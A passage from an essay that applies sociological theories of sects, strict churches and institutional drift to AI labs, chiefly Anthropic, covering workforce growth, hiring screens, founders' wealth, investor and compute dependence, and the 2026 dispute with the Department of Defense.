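| OpenAI, February to late 2023 | 375 | 770 | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, January to late 2023 | 85 | 300 | At least 72% |
| Anthropic, late 2023 to September 2026 | 300 | 5,300 | At least 94% |

These shares of newcomers are minimums because some of the original staff will have left. Even at the minimums, newcomers became a majority at both labs within about a year, which would take decades in a sect that grew only through births.

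The effect on a lab's average commitment is easy to calculate. If s is the share of original staff, then:

average commitment = s × (original staff's commitment) + (1 − s) × (newcomers' commitment)

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's first 85 employees scored 9 out of 10 for commitment to safety, that everyone hired later scored 6, and that nobody left. The average would fall to 6.85 at 300 employees and 6.05 at 5,300. More than two-thirds of the decline would have happened during 2023, when the company was still small. After that, the average would depend almost entirely on who the newcomers were, because the original staff would be too few to affect it much.

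*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to use evidence to do the most good. Later hiring has had to fill other kinds of jobs. In August 2026 the company had more than 500 open positions, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Few people take up sales because they care about AI safety, though a salesperson may care about it as much as a researcher does.

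The typical employee is also very new. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that median tenure at Anthropic was roughly nine months. This is an outsider's estimate, but the headcounts make it plausible. Anthropic grew from 300 people in late 2023 to 5,300 in September 2026. If that growth was steady, the company doubled about every eight months, and at least half the staff had been there for eight months or less. New employees have had little time to absorb a culture from longer-serving colleagues, whom they outnumber.

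An average matters only if ordinary employees have some say. At most companies they have little, and Anthropic's seven co-founders will keep a great deal of control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single founders' share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. But Anthropic will also issue its other employees a class of stock that pays nothing and carries votes on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the kind of people Anthropic hires will affect how well one of its main safeguards works.

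### Why recruits are less committed than they seem

Labs can choose their new members, which is an advantage over sects that grow through births. Anthropic tries to choose people who care about its mission. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held culture interviews since its first day, but two former employees told Mills that this question is newer.

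Regression to the mean limits how well any such interview can work. Interviewers can observe only apparent commitment, a mixture of true commitment and things like charm, nerves and preparation. A candidate who makes an outstanding impression is probably committed, but has probably also had some luck. The formula is the same as for parents and children:

expected true commitment = applicants' mean + reliability × (apparent commitment − applicants' mean)

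Reliability is the share of the differences in apparent commitment that reflects real differences between candidates. If interviews were perfect it would be 1, and if they were useless it would be 0. In these invented cases, the lab always hires people who appear to score 85 out of 100:

| Situation | Applicants' mean | Reliability | Expected true commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known lab that attracts mostly believers | 70 | 0.6 | 79 |
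| Famous lab that pays very well | 50 | 0.6 | 71 |
| Famous lab whose applicants have had coaching | 50 | 0.3 | 60.5 |

The interviewers would see no difference between the three cases, because the people they hire make an equally good impression in each. The cases differ in who applies and how much they have rehearsed. The lab could compensate by becoming choosier, but only up to a point. In the second case, it could restore the true average to 79 by hiring only people who appeared to score about 98. In the third, even people who appeared to score a perfect 100 would have an expected true score of only 65.

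Both changes in the table have probably happened at Anthropic to some extent. Fore found base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 on offer for one senior grade of software engineer, and some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had told an interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer seemed to dislike the answer. Anyone who reads that post learns which answer to give. Giving it requires no sacrifice, so a demand that does require one screens people better than a question does.

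Anthropic's founders passed a harder test than an interview when they gave up their jobs at OpenAI to start a company that might have failed, so their apparent commitment was a more reliable sign of their true commitment. Recruits chosen by interview can therefore be less committed than the founders even if nobody loses their convictions after joining. This doesn't mean that most recruits are insincere, since in all three invented cases the people hired are still more committed than the average applicant.

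### Wealth comes first to the founding generation

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day but has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that the listing made hundreds of people millionaires.

In Niebuhr's theory, a sect's second generation is both wealthier and less committed than its first. At a lab, wealth and weaker conviction are more likely to appear in different groups of employees. Kedrosky points out that earlier employees may hold shares from when the price was low, whereas newer ones received theirs at much higher prices. The largest fortunes should therefore belong to people who joined when the company was small and its success was uncertain, who are also the most likely to have joined for the mission.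 Later hires, whose motives Dario Amodei has reportedly questioned, have on average gained much less.

The wealth is also of a different kind. A prosperous Methodist of the 1850s might have owned a farm or a shop, which gave him a stake in the society around his church. An Anthropic employee's wealth is largely a stake in Anthropic, so the employee may lose money directly if the company gives up revenue for safety. Someone with $10 million, all in company shares, would lose $5 million if a safety decision halved the share price. If they had already sold nine-tenths of their shares, they would lose $500,000.

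Employees who sell their shares may become freer to support caution, even if selling looks like a loss of faith. The stock offering gave some shareholders a chance to sell, as Anthropic's filing provides for existing holders to sell shares alongside the company and keep the proceeds. But people with several million dollars in the bank can retire. If the early employees get rich and leave, the average commitment at Anthropic will fall even if wealth hasn't changed anyone's mind.

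Some employees have promised to give much of their money away. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have committed to donating 80 percent of their wealth. The practice seems to go back several years. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, which covers October 2022 to May 2023, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity and saying all the co-founders had done so. He warns that he is reconstructing conversations from memory.

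A pledge to give shares to charity is good evidence that someone's motives go beyond personal wealth, but it doesn't remove their interest in a high share price. If an employee has pledged 80 percent of $10 million in shares and the price halves, the charities lose $4 million and the employee loses $1 million. A donor who cares about those charities may mind their loss as much as a personal one, and could even feel a duty to keep the price up.

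### Whether wealth has weakened support for caution

No one appears to have compared the views of richer and poorer employees at any of these labs, so there is no direct evidence that wealth has made anyone less cautious. The closest evidence is Mills's report that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company also told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Both reports are about growth and recruits' motives, and they would be just as true if money attracted less committed people without changing anyone after they arrived.

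The company's decisions are not much clearer as evidence. While its value was soaring, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity work, and lost government contracts because it refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its technology. Mills notes that these choices may not have reduced revenue overall, since Anthropic's Claude app reached the top of the American app store charts after the dispute with the military. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei answers a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a longer list of costly choices, and Calvin has his own list that points the other way. If Amodei's list is accurate, great wealth did not stop the company's leaders from making expensive decisions, but that is not evidence of what the several thousand other shareholders on the staff would accept.

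A better test would ask employees how large a fall in the share price they would accept for a specific safety measure, and compare their answers by when they joined and the value of the shares they still hold. Niebuhr's theory predicts that people who joined later will accept a smaller fall, regardless of what they own. If financial exposure is the cause, the answers should depend on the value of their shares, and early employees who have kept all of theirs might be the most reluctant.

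The mobility argument leaves out that employees can also push a lab toward strictness. Anthropic warned investors that if staff felt it was not living up to its safety values, morale could fall and some could leave. This has already happened on a small scale. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns, and he spoke to protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. When someone like Coxon leaves, the remaining employees are on average a little less likely to object to the next decision, even if none of them has changed their mind.

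## How strict demands hold a group together

When someone as committed as Coxon leaves, the group can also become less rewarding for the committed people who stay. In papers published between 1988 and 1994, the economist Laurence Iannaccone based a theory of strict religion on this dependence between members. It explains how a group can benefit from rules that seem only to burden its members, such as bans on coffee or alcohol.

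Members of a religious group together produce much of what they enjoy. A service is better when everybody sings, and a sick member gets more help when others are willing to visit. But members can also be free riders, who enjoy what the group produces while contributing little to it. A group with many free riders has less to offer everyone. In *Sacrifice and stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) applied this idea to communes, political parties and work groups as well as religions.

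Carvalho (2018), in *Religious Clubs*, uses the Summer of Love as an example. In 1967 students gathered in the Haight-Ashbury district of San Francisco and gave away food, clothing and medical care. When they returned the next year, people with no interest in the movement's ideals came too, wanting free food and housing, and the movement collapsed.

A church can't easily expel its free riders, because effort and sincerity are hard to observe, but it can demand a sacrifice that is easy to observe. Iannaccone defined strictness as how much a group makes activities outside the group harder for its members. Carvalho describes two effects of strictness. Screening keeps out half-hearted people, who decide that membership isn't worth the trouble. Substitution leads the people who do join to give the group more of their time, because they have less to do elsewhere. Cox, in *Religious Fundamentalism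 and the Art of Motorcycle Club Maintenance*, finds substitution among the Hells Angels, whose members wore the same filthy clothes until the clothes fell apart. A member dressed like that couldn't take a part-time job in a bank, for example, which left him more time for motorcycles.

### A small model of a costly rule

An invented example shows how a rule that burdens every member can still leave some of them better off. Suppose 60 people might join a group. Ten are committed and would each put in 8 units of effort, 20 are moderate and would put in 5, and 30 are casual and would put in 2. The group can't tell them apart. Each person's gain from joining is:

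net benefit = v × average effort − cost of the rule

Here v is how much a person values what the group produces. It is 3 for committed people, 1 for moderate people and 0.5 for casual people. People join if their net benefit would be above zero. The rule imposes the same burden on every member. To keep the arithmetic simple, it doesn't change how hard anyone works, so the example covers screening but not substitution.

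| | Strict rule (cost 8) | Milder rule (cost 4) | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Committed | Committed and moderate | Everyone |
| Members | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Average effort | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Total effort | 80 | 180 | 240 |
| Net benefit to a committed person | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Net benefit to a moderate person | Stays out | 2 | 4 |
| Net benefit to a casual person | Stays out | Stays out | 2 |

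With no rule, a committed member gets 3 × 4 = 12. The strict rule takes 8 from that member's payoff and produces nothing, but it keeps everyone else out, which doubles the average effort from 4 to 8. The committed member then gets 3 × 8 − 8 = 16. If the group could recognize the other 50 people and turn them away without the rule, its committed members would get 3 × 8 = 24, so the rule is only a second-best solution.

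A rule can also be too strict. In this example, a burden of 8 is just enough to keep moderate people out, and anything more is wasted. If the burden were above 12, the committed members would be better off with no rule, and above 24 they would leave too.

Dean Kelley, the church researcher whose 1972 book started the debate about strict churches, did not think strictness had such a limit. Iannaccone did, and said that the best level depends on who the members are. Ferguson (2014), in *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth*, tested Iannaccone's view on American Protestants. In a national survey, liberal Protestants disapproved of premarital sex more than people with no religion did, but were no more opposed to alcohol. Moderate and conservative Protestants disapproved more of both. Ferguson then looked at which congregations were growing and found that a prohibition affected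 growth only if it matched the preferences of the people the congregation was likely to attract. A church whose likely members don't object to alcohol should therefore not expect to grow by banning it.

Figures on giving broadly fit the theory. In *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, McBride (2014) reports survey data from 1987 to 1989 in which members of strict American churches gave an average of 3.4 percent of their income, compared with 2.2 percent in less strict ones. One exception was the Jehovah's Witnesses in the sample, who gave 2.0 percent, less than the Presbyterians' 2.5 percent, although many Witnesses also give a lot of time to preaching. The averages don't prove that screening is the cause, since strict churches may be better at teaching people to give.

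### What happens when a group relaxes

The example also shows why one relaxation can lead to another. The ten committed members would never choose the milder rule for their own benefit, because it would reduce what they get from 16 to 14. The first relaxation has to come from others, such as leaders who want a larger group, or children and new recruits already inside.

Once the group adopts the milder rule, 20 moderate members join and outnumber the original ten. Dropping the rule altogether would raise the newcomers' net benefit from 2 to 4, so if members vote, the majority will drop it. The casual people then join, and average effort falls to 4. Sociologists describe a similar loop among prosperous sect members, but here nobody has to get richer or change their mind, because each relaxation brings in people who prefer the next one.

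Total effort triples over the same period, from 80 to 240. Leaders who judge the group by its size or output will think it is thriving, while its founding members find it less worthwhile every year, and both are right by their own measures. Relaxing the rule isn't necessarily a mistake, since the total net benefit to everyone who joins rises from 160 under the strict rule to 260 with no rule.

The second step depends on moderate members having the power to change the rules. Founders who keep control can refuse to change them, even if the majority wants to, though the founders may want growth themselves.

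### Why groups keep some free riders

McBride thinks Iannaccone's theory leaves out where committed members come from. Strict churches still have plenty of free riders. Nearly eight million Jehovah's Witnesses preach from door to door each month, and about as many other people attend their meetings without actively contributing. Mormon bishops go further and direct home visits and other help to members who they know contribute little. A group that wanted only to screen out free riders would not let people attend without contributing, or send them help.

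McBride's explanation is that people become more willing to contribute as they get used to a group's beliefs and practices. New members take more than they give at first, but some later become reliable contributors. Suppose the strict group in the invented example loses one of its ten committed members each year and admits nobody else. It will be gone in ten years. Under the milder rule, it would have 20 moderate members at any time, and if one of them became committed each year, that would make up for the loss. The committed members would get 14 instead of 16 under this rule. McBride argues that strict demands still help, because they deter the people who are least likely ever to contribute. Groups like the Amish screen out nearly all outsiders and rely on their own children for new members.

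If McBride is right, a lab can hire people who don't yet care much about safety without drifting, provided they come to care after they arrive. That probably requires working for a while with colleagues who already care, and many of Anthropic's staff are too new to have done so for long.

The theory also has trouble explaining churches that make modest demands. Makowsky (2010) points out in *A Theory of Liberal Churches* that in Iannaccone's original model, where all members are alike, the best amount of sacrifice is always none or everything. Most real churches fall in between. Makowsky estimated from a 2005 survey that the average American gave a congregation time and money worth about 3.6 percent of what they could have earned by working as much as possible.

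Makowsky simulated a population in which people earn different wages. Low earners give a group more time, while high earners give it more money. Strict demands get more out of each member, but they reduce what members can earn and put off richer people. Moderate groups can succeed by balancing these effects, and in some runs of the simulation they dominated. A group that eases its early demands may therefore stop partway and stay moderately strict for a long time.

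Carvalho and the economist Mark Koyama extend the point about wages, arguing that a group whose members earn little will impose strict rules to get more of their time, while a group whose members can earn a lot will relax its rules and raise money from them. They apply this to European Jews in the nineteenth century, when emancipation opened the wider economy to them. A liberal Reform movement grew in Germany, and an ultra-Orthodox movement, stricter than traditional Judaism, appeared in Eastern Europe. A frontier lab needs its employees' effort, but it also needs enormous sums for computing power, so it has a similar reason to drop demands that deter people with money.

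### Communes and kibbutzim

Communes are a good test of the theory because they fail if their members don't work for one another. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected historical records on 83 nineteenth-century American communes and compared the constraints and rituals each commune imposed on its members with how long it lasted.

Communes that demanded more of their members generally lasted longer. This relationship was weaker in secular communes than in religious ones, according to the summary in *Religious costly signal induces more trustworthiness than secular costly signal* (Chvaja, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2023). The paper also notes that historical records can't show which caused which. Strict demands may have helped communes last, or already close-knit communes may have been able to demand more.

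Religious communes also lasted much longer than secular ones. In an earlier study of 143 communes, 63 percent of religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17 percent of secular ones. Stark and Bainbridge offered the explanation that members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, while members of a secular one expect life to improve soon and leave if it doesn't. This explanation doesn't involve free riders.

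More recent data are less favorable to both explanations. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000. After adjusting for other differences, they found that a commune's size, age and ownership of its land had significant direct effects on its survival, but religion did not. They had also expected joining fees and shared income to help by deterring free riders, but neither predicted survival. However, the study covered only five years, and its sample came from a voluntary directory that about 700 communes had declined to join. The sample also included undemanding groups, such as vegetarians sharing a city loft.

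The best evidence about individuals comes from Israeli kibbutzim, communities whose members traditionally share all their income equally. Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, paired members of religious and secular kibbutzim with anonymous partners from their own kibbutz. Each pair played a game in which they drew on a shared resource. Both players benefit if they hold back, but each is tempted to take more. Religious men who went to synagogue every day cooperated more than anyone else. Religious men who went less often were no more cooperative than religious women, who have fewer duties to pray in a group.

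This comparison is useful because these men all belonged to the same religion and lived under the same general rules, but differed in how often they took part in a time-consuming ritual. It still doesn't show that attending synagogue makes a man cooperative, since cooperative men may be more willing to attend. In the published version of *Does It Pay To Pray?*, Ruffle and Sosis allow for both possibilities.

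### Do costly demands work without religion?

AI labs are secular, so the weak result for secular communes matters more here than the strong one for religious communes. Later studies of secular groups add little more support for the idea that strict demands hold a group together. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (Shaver, DiVietro and colleagues, 2018) compared 11 groups, including four American fraternities that demand a lot of their members. Fraternities that demanded more did not have more trust than those that demanded less. According to Chvaja and colleagues, fraternity members were also no more cooperative in an economic game than members of student clubs that were easy to join.

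Chvaja and colleagues ran three experiments comparing the same sacrifice made for religious or secular reasons. In the first, 473 people in Spain rated how trustworthy they found the writers of Facebook posts. Some posts described walking the pilgrimage route to Santiago de Compostela, either 115 kilometers in four days or 800 kilometers in 35. The writer was either a believer walking for religious reasons or a non-believer taking on a personal challenge. Christians rated the religious posts and non-believers rated the secular ones. Across the three experiments, people trusted walkers more than non-walkers and long-distance walkers more than short-distance ones. Secular walks earned some trust, but both effects were stronger when the walk was religious. The ratings were first impressions of strangers, so they don't show how well colleagues cooperate.

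The most encouraging secular evidence comes from a laboratory experiment, which the researchers described in a 2013 Oxford University Press publication. Participants could choose which group to join, and could keep money or put it into a group fund that increased its value. In the "high sacrifice" groups, each dollar a person kept was worth only 55 cents. Carvalho reports that people joined these groups voluntarily and ended up better off, mainly because the penalty screened out those who wanted to keep their money. The experiment was close to a pure test of Iannaccone's theory, and the predicted effect appeared without any religion.

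These findings may be compatible if a cost can screen people in a secular group without making them trust each other afterwards. In the laboratory, the penalty fell on keeping the money, the behavior that harmed the group. An unpleasant fraternity initiation doesn't penalize harmful behavior, and someone might endure it only to attend the parties. Shaver and colleagues suggest another explanation, that secular groups lack repeated rituals tied to supernatural beliefs.

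Chvaja and colleagues add that no one can check whether a god exists, whereas members of a secular group can always question whether a rule is worth following. AI labs seem likely to face this difficulty. An Adventist doesn't expect keeping the Sabbath to produce measurable results. But if a lab delays a model for safety reasons, and a rival then releases an equally capable one without any visible harm, employees can fairly ask what the delay achieved. The lab may have a good answer, but it has to give one each time. Examining sacrifices in this way is healthy for an organization, but it also makes them easier to give up.

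### What a lab demands, and from whom

Iannaccone's theory addresses free-riding, which companies can mostly prevent by other means. A church doesn't pay its members by results or dismiss the lazy ones, but a lab can do both, so it doesn't need strange rules to get employees to write code. Care about safety is harder to manage because a manager can count finished experiments more easily than doubts that an employee never mentioned. Also, if a lab has a reputation for caution, everyone who works there benefits, including people who do nothing to earn it. A lab founded over safety may therefore have a free-rider problem with safety, which is supposed to make it different.

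A demand would help with that problem only if it fell on individual employees and was easier to bear for people who care about safety than for others. Otherwise it may select for something else. Cox recalls that the exams at the end of the first year of his economics doctorate cut a class of about 20 to half a dozen. In his view they tested endurance more than academic skill. A demanding lab could likewise end up with extremely hard-working people who are no more concerned about safety than anyone else.

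Lower pay than competitors offer is the most obvious demand on staff, but it only partly passes this test. An ambitious researcher with no interest in safety might take a pay cut to work on some of the best models in the world. Lower pay was probably a better screen when Anthropic was small, because the company had less prestige to make up for it. At the salaries Anthropic now offers, most people give up little money by joining. A compulsory pledge to give away most of one's shares would be a real demand, like a tithe, but the pledge that Vendrov remembers seems to have been optional.

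When a lab refuses a project, the company bears most of the loss. Anthropic's leaders can point to a list of commercially costly choices, but employees feel these mostly through their shares, so their losses depend on how many shares they own, not on what they believe. A refusal can still affect who applies. Because the company gave up money, the refusal gives recruits evidence of its intentions, and people who wanted to do the refused work will go elsewhere.

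Slower releases are a better screen because they burden researchers as well as the company. The people who built a model have to wait to see it used, and a rival may announce something similar first. Someone who works mainly for recognition will mind this more than someone who thinks the extra testing is worthwhile. But the delay has to be long, since a few extra weeks of testing would deter hardly anyone.

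Secrecy works more like the Hells Angels' clothes, which make it harder for members to mix with outsiders. Cox notes that leading universities often look down on professors who do outside consulting, which keeps them in seminars with their colleagues. Similarly, a researcher who can't publish or discuss current work has trouble building a reputation outside the lab, and may find it harder to leave. Secrecy may well increase commitment to the lab, but it doesn't select for people who care about safety, since any company with valuable trade secrets would require it. It also leaves employees who are worried about a decision with fewer people to consult.

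The demands that weigh most on employees are therefore largely ones that any ambitious AI company would make, while those most closely connected with safety fall mainly on the company. Iannaccone's theory predicts that when a strict church drops its distinctive rules, average effort will fall and members will notice that the services are worse. A lab, by contrast, could abandon its demanding safety commitments but keep its secrecy, difficult hiring process and prestige. Its staff might then work as hard as before and its products might be just as good, so neither its managers nor its customers would have an obvious sign of the change.

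## How investors, governments and professional managers press a group to conform

Hiring, wealth and free-riding change a group through its members, but a group can also drift while its members' convictions stay the same. It needs an organization to outlast its founders, and it depends on outsiders who can withhold money, supplies or legal permission.

### From founders to officeholders

Max Weber called a leader's authority charismatic when followers obey because they believe the leader has extraordinary gifts. Such authority is hard to pass on, because when the leader dies, followers must decide who should lead next and by what right. They usually settle on tradition or written rules, a change Weber called routinization. Lu and Lang, in *Impact of the State on the Evolution of a Sect*, treat routinization as a prelude to a sect becoming a church, because the leader now holds an office with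 set duties.

When a mob killed the Mormons' founder, Joseph Smith, in 1844, his followers had no agreed rule of succession. They split into several groups, and the largest moved to the Great Salt Lake area. That church later began choosing its longest-serving apostle as president. Successions became orderly, but every new president has already spent many years in the church's administration.

Anthropic has written some of its succession rules in advance. Mowshowitz reads its stock-market filing as leaving the founders in charge until enough of them have left, after which the Long-Term Benefit Trust takes over. The company still relies heavily on Dario Amodei, whose reputation is among the risk factors it lists for investors, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). At OpenAI, personal authority has already outweighed the authority of office. The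 directors used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but they took him back within days because nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

Succession is one of several problems that lasting organizations face. In the early 1960s the American sociologist Thomas O'Dea described five dilemmas that religious movements face as they become institutions. In each, something the group needs in order to survive also weakens what it is trying to preserve.

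O'Dea described a dilemma of mixed motivation. A movement needs permanent jobs, and these attract people who want security and status as well as people who share its aims. Early Methodist preachers in America rode long circuits for a small allowance, which few people would have done for the money. By the late nineteenth century, a Methodist minister could expect a salary and a house, and often had a seminary education. The ministry had become a respectable profession, much as safety research at a leading lab has become a well-paid career.

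The symbolic dilemma concerns worship. People can share a religious experience only if they give it a regular form, but that form can lose its effect with repetition. Turner (1970) argues in *The Decline of Methodism* that belief among English Methodists became less certain as the church played down personal religious experience and its members became less disciplined in their practice. The safety reports that labs publish with new models could similarly lose their effect if employees come to see them as paperwork.

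The administration that holds a large movement together can also alienate its ordinary members. Methodist leaders argued that merging with other churches would let them close redundant chapels, but Turner found that mergers caused conflict because they threatened the chapels' independence. However, he found little evidence for the common belief that commitment is weaker in large, bureaucratic churches. A lab's growing bureaucracy is therefore not enough to show that its staff care less.

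In the dilemma of delimitation, a group has to turn its ideals into specific rules, which people can then obey without caring about the ideals. The Assemblies of God once expressed its separation from the world through rules against public swimming, professional sports and medicine, but Lu and Lang note that it gave these up as its members' needs and attitudes changed. A lab that turns "be careful" into a list of tests must likewise choose between keeping rules that no longer fit and revising them until they demand little.

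O'Dea's last dilemma is about power. A movement that starts by persuading people may later get a government to enforce its views, and then it can't tell whether people believe or are only obeying. Martin Luther's movement survived partly because German princes such as Philip of Hesse protected it. After 1555, princes could choose between Lutheranism and Catholicism for their territories, so many people were Lutheran because of where they lived. If a lab persuades a government to make its safety practices compulsory, its competitors may likewise comply without being convinced.

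### Why organizations in one field grow alike

O'Dea's dilemmas arise inside a group. In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell examined how outside pressure makes organizations in the same field so similar. Competition can contribute by eliminating methods that don't work. They argued that organizations also grow alike because they need legitimacy, meaning that others accept them as proper organizations of their kind, and that this happens even when nobody can show that the common method is better.

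In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways organizations come to resemble each other. Others that control something an organization needs, such as funding or a license, can coerce it. It can imitate an organization that seems successful, particularly when nobody knows what works. And its managers may have trained at the same schools and worked at the same firms as managers elsewhere, so they share ideas about how to run an organization.

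The safety policies of AI companies look like imitation. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three companies named dangerous capabilities to watch for and described safeguards for models that reach them. Nobody knew whether such policies would prevent a disaster, and DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to imitate each other under this kind of uncertainty. California has since added coercion by passing a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

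The rest of the industry moved toward Anthropic, so this similarity is not drift, but it may make later drift easier. Once every major developer has a safety policy, having one no longer sets a lab apart, and managers who want to loosen their lab's policy can point to competitors with weaker ones.

Both labs have also hired experienced executives from ordinary technology firms. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had worked at Airbnb, and Mike Krieger, who became its head of product in 2024, co-founded Instagram. In 2025 OpenAI chose Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, to run its consumer and business products. Anthropic has since appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer, a kind of post that many large companies have.

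Research on religion gives some reason to expect professional managers to reduce a group's tension with the surrounding society. Lu and Lang cite Stark and Finke's argument that full-time clergy, chosen for their education and formal ordination, tend to make peace with that society. They also cite Lawson's finding that educated Adventist leaders cared a great deal about their church's public image. The evidence from the labs covers only hiring. It shows how the habits of other companies could enter, but nobody has traced a change in safety policy to an executive's background.

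### Dependence on capital and computing power

The best evidence of coercion at the labs concerns money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it published its filing in October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. It had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments are fixed even though Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

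Fixed computing contracts make caution more expensive. Suppose a lab has revenue of $120 billion a year and spends $100 billion on computing, for a profit of $20 billion. If it gives up a quarter of its business as too dangerous, revenue falls to $90 billion. The lab still makes $15 billion if it can also cut its computing bill by a quarter, but it loses $10 billion if the bill is fixed. The real loss would be smaller if the lab could resell the spare computing power or use it for research, but the decision would still cost much more than it would have without the contracts.

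Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Fortune (2026) expected them to be among the biggest winners when the company went public. Amazon's stake includes nonvoting preferred stock, according to a company statement quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon can't use that stock to elect directors, so any influence it has is more likely to come from the computing power it supplies. OpenAI had a similar relationship with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. This dependence can matter even if a supplier never asks a lab to relax its safety rules, because the lab's managers know they can pay for computing only if revenue keeps growing or investors stay confident.

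Going public adds many more investors, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing already shows the company adapting to them. He thinks it tries to sound as normal as possible, mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic does warn investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports.

The filing's tone is weak evidence of drift, because securities law shapes what companies can say when they sell shares. Anthropic (2026) cited the rule that governs such announcements even in its short June notice of the draft filing, and added that the notice was not an offer to sell anything. The plans in the filing matter more than its tone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would not unilaterally slow frontier model development, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it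 could use AI to improve AI. Shareholders who bought on that basis would have grounds to complain about a pause.

### A sect that became legal

Governments have more direct ways to change a group than investors do. Lu and Lang studied what happened when Taiwan's government stopped repressing Yiguan Dao, a Chinese sect that combines elements of several religions. The government banned the sect in 1953, and police raided its meetings and detained members. It grew anyway and became legal in 1987.

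Repression had kept the sect from developing a stable organization. Its 18 divisions worked separately, and some limited contact between their own branches so that police couldn't trace one from another. Each local leader had a personal following, and when a senior leader died, these followings often broke away. Members believed salvation depended on a living patriarch with a mandate from heaven. Rival claimants proved their mandate through spirit-writing, a ritual in which believers received written messages from the gods, so anyone with a convincing message could start a new branch.

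After 1987 the main divisions changed much as Weber described. Their joint headquarters declared that the line of patriarchs had ended and that no new patriarch would appear. Nearly all the divisions then gave up spirit-writing. The largest, Fayi Chongde, replaced personal followings with geographical districts run by groups of leaders, and set up ten specialist teams for tasks from managing documents to cooking. Most divisions began training their leaders in multi-year courses. Better-educated leaders revised the doctrine, correcting a misunderstanding of Buddhist terms and dropping an oath that called for lightning to kill anyone who left the sect.

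Legal status probably wasn't the only cause. Fayi Chongde was already recruiting college students as celibate, full-time religious workers in the 1970s, and the sect's large educational program began in the mid-1980s. Taiwan was also becoming richer and better educated. Some branches refused to register even when they could, and have stayed secret. Lu and Lang could study only branches that had registered and admitted researchers, which were likely the most accommodating. Accommodation also didn't increase the sect's share of Taiwan's population, which fell from 2.2 percent in 1989 to 1.5 percent in 2003.

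The case suggests that acceptance can change a group more than hostility does. No government has banned a safety-founded lab, but governments can offer labs something like the official acceptance that Yiguan Dao gained in 1987. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. By mid-2025 the company had a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. These facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She also found that Anthropic's usage policy for the military had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic and the American government were getting closer until the autumn of 2025.

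### The dispute with the Department of Defense

That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, which its policy for the department had always prohibited.

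Its reasons were narrower than a general objection to military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive supported partially autonomous weapons and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

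The dispute became public in early 2026 and escalated quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from doing business with it |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
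| March 9 | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| March 26 | Lin temporarily blocks the government's actions |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
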